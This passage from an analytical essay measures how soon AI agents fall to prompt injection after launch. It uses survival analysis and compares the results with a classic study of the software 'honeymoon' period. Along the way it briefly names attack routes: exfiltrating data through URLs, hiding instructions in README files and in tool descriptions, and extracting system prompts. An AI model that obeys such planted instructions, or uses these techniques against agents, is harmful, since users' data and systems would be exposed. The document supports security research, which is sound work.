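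However, attention has grown. Constantin's four attacks, from four teams, appeared within about ten days in July 2026. One target, Claude for Chrome, had been open to all Max subscribers since the previous November. It has no row in the table because the attack on it, a forged click, was probably not an injection.

Recent products also have a shorter history, so their measured gaps would tend to be shorter even if nothing had changed. By the end of November 2026, an agent launched on 1 October had been public for 60 days, so any gap measured for it must be 60 days or less. An agent launched in 2023 has had more than three years for a slow demonstration to appear.

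### Counting an agent that is still unbroken

Medical researchers have a similar problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They don't know how long those patients will live, but dropping them would make the treatment look worse than it is. Survival analysis uses the fact that these patients lived at least until the trial ended. The usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, counts them as at risk for as long as they were observed, then removes them without counting a death.

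If only data theft or code execution counts, Atlas had no dated demonstration in its first week, so its gap is more than 7 days, but how much more is unknown. Bing Chat's gap under this rule is at least 128 days, and the other nine products have the gaps given above.

On every day when at least one agent falls to an attack, the method multiplies the share still unbroken by the fraction of the watched agents that survived that day:

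| Day | Agents still under watch | Broken that day | Calculation | Share still unbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 1 (Notion) | 10/11 | 91% |
| 2 | 10 | 2 (computer use, Cowork) | 91% × 8/10 | 73% |
| 7 | 8 | 2 (plugins, Antigravity) | 73% × 6/8 | 55% |
| 25 | 5 | 1 (Operator) | 55% × 4/5 | 44% |

Six agents remain unbroken after day 7, but Atlas then leaves the count because nothing is known about its later weeks, so only five are still counted on day 25. The share unbroken drops below half that day, making the median gap 25 days. Leaving Atlas out entirely gave a median of 16 days. Treating its 7 known days as a completed gap would give 7 days, but it would count Atlas as broken without a demonstration.

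The same method shows how much missing products could affect the median under the standard count. If five unrecorded agents had each gone a year without a public demonstration, adding them would raise the median publication gap from 7 days to 25. With twelve such agents, the median would be undefined, because more than half of the 23 products would still have had no public demonstration at the end of the year.

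Nobody knows whether the true number is five, twelve or none. Listing launches before anyone knows which products will fail would solve part of this problem, but it would not explain why an agent remained unbroken. Survival analysis assumes that agents that drop out of the count are as secure as those that stay, and that researchers keep examining all of them. A little-known agent that nobody has attacked for a year does not meet the second condition, so that year is almost no evidence of its resistance.

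If researchers have reported a flaw in an agent but not yet published it, the agent counts as broken for the discovery gap and unbroken for the publication gap. LayerX's attack on six AI browsers was reported but unpublished from October 2025 until mid-2026.

### The honeymoon in ordinary software

There is no published series of launch-to-demonstration gaps for agents to check these numbers against. The closest figure is for MCP, the standard for connecting agents to outside services. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes that MCP appeared in November 2024 without any way for services to verify who was connecting. It also notes that the first study of tool poisoning, which hides instructions in the description an agent reads before using a tool, followed five months later, in April 2025. The longer gap is not surprising, because MCP is a technical standard with a narrower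 audience than a new browser, and a formal study takes longer to write than a social media post.

Ordinary software has much better records than AI agents do. *SoK* (2026), a study of how language models have changed the search for software flaws, uses 304,028 entries published since 2018 in the CVE List, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. It measures a flaw's age from the release that introduced it, and calculates the time to a fix using advisories that record when the developer received the report. For agents, much of this information has to come from blog posts, some of them undated.

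*Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) is the classic study of the time from software release to first flaw. It matches the release dates of 700 versions of 38 popular programs, including operating systems, web browsers and servers, with more than 30,000 vulnerabilities disclosed between 1999 and early 2008. For each version, it measures the days until the first public report of an exploitable flaw, which is close to the publication gap.

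Clark and colleagues found that people are often slow to find flaws at the start of a software product's life, a period they called the honeymoon. The median wait for the first vulnerability was 110 days, and individual waits ranged from one day to more than three years. In 62% of releases, the first vulnerability took longer to appear than the second did after it. At the median, the first wait was 1.54 times the second. Software engineers had instead expected people to find flaws fastest just after release, while the easy ones were still there, and more slowly later.

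Their explanation is that attackers need time to learn a program. Most of the evidence comes from reused code. Of the first flaws found after a release, 77% also affected earlier versions, so they had gone unnoticed in older code and were not obvious new mistakes. Inherited flaws also had a shorter honeymoon, relative to the next flaw, than flaws in new code. A few people had already studied the old code, and their knowledge carried over to the new release.

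Agents have had a much shorter honeymoon than the software Clark and colleagues studied. The median for agents is 7 days, about a sixteenth of the 110 days for that software. Clark and colleagues counted only exploitable flaws, so it is fairer to compare only demonstrations that stole data or ran code. The survival estimate for those is 25 days, still less than a quarter of 110.

Familiarity probably explains much of this. An attacker has to learn how a new operating system works before breaking it, but already knows a new agent's main weakness, because all of these agents tend to follow instructions in the text they read. A new agent is therefore like a release built largely from old code, even when its developer wrote the surrounding program from scratch.

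Three of the eleven agents also launched with flaws that researchers already knew about. OpenAI released plugins widely while the image-link route was public and unfixed, Antigravity had flaws that Rehberger had reported to Windsurf, and Cowork had a weakness he had reported in Claude's chat. Clark and colleagues called such releases "less than zero", put their share at about 21%, and found that including them cut the median wait to 83 days.

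The comparison has limits. Most of the 700 releases were new versions of existing programs, whereas the agents are mostly first releases. If anything, that should have made the agents slower to break. The software in that study is also about twenty years old, and the market for security research has grown since, so a modern program might have a shorter honeymoon than 110 days. Developers also keep changing agents after launch, often by swapping in a new model. Clark and colleagues would have timed each version separately, whereas the agent table has one entry per product.

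### What could shorten or lengthen the gap

Techniques that work on one agent often work on the next. Researchers used URLs carrying stolen data against ChatGPT in 2023 and against Notion and Antigravity in 2025, and they used README files against Gemini CLI and Cortex Code. Mindgard describes obtaining a product's system prompt as a key step in finding flaws, and had done so with other AI products before Antigravity. Researchers can try known techniques on each new agent, so discovery gaps should shorten as more attacks are published.

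Publicity may have a similar effect. Clark and colleagues suggested that a first flaw might act like "blood in the water", drawing other attackers to the same product, but left the idea for later work. Antigravity fits this idea, since PromptArmor, Rehberger and Mindgard had all published findings by 25 November, a week after launch. But they may have been working in parallel, each attracted by the famous launch rather than by the others' findings.

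Automated tools could also speed up the search. *SoK* counted about 2,600 records in the CVE List that credit a system based on a language model with the discovery, which is under 1% of all entries since 2018. The count misses discoveries by uncredited systems, and it covers ordinary vulnerabilities. But some of the flaws that made injections dangerous, such as the incomplete command checks in Gemini CLI and Cortex Code, are ordinary vulnerabilities, and a program that reads code can look for them on launch day.

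More capable models do not necessarily lengthen the gap. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* reports a correlation of 0.64 between a model's capability and its vulnerability on BIPIA, a set of indirect injection tests. Models that are better at following instructions may also be better at following planted ones. Developers now train models to ignore injections, so the relation may have weakened, and PromptArmor regarded Opus 4.5 as harder to manipulate than Haiku. This did not affect the date of the first demonstration against Cowork, because a researcher could choose the weaker model.

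A slow rollout can lengthen the gap in a way that benefits users. Anthropic limited Claude for Chrome to 1,000 testers for 91 days before opening it to all Max subscribers, which gave it time to fix flaws found during the pilot. Those flaws did not affect the gap, which is counted from the wider release. OpenAI hopes for a similar benefit from the automated attacker it built to find attacks on Atlas before outsiders do.

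Bug bounties affect only the publication gap. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined AI companies' rules for reporting flaws and found that the companies had been slow to accept reports of some kinds of AI attack. Academics published the first method for copying a model through its answers in 2016, but no company confirmed that it would accept reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Companies addressed prompt injection much faster. In the paper's dataset, 70% of the policies' mentions of AI date from 2023 and 2024, compared with under half of the AI incidents and research articles. If more developers accept reports and pay for them, more researchers will probably wait for a fix before publishing, and publication gaps will grow even if the agents are no harder to break.

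Private arrangements go further, because outsiders may never learn of a flaw. In September 2026, six months after the Cortex Code disclosure, Snowflake (2026) announced that it might give PromptArmor access to selected features before release. PromptArmor will report its findings privately and work with Snowflake's engineers on fixes, starting with a new sandbox for Cortex Code. The two companies plan to share "appropriate lessons" afterwards. This could make Snowflake's next agent safer, since the team that broke Cortex Code in two days would have tested it before release. It also makes one of the most active finders of such flaws less likely to publish an attack in that agent's first week.
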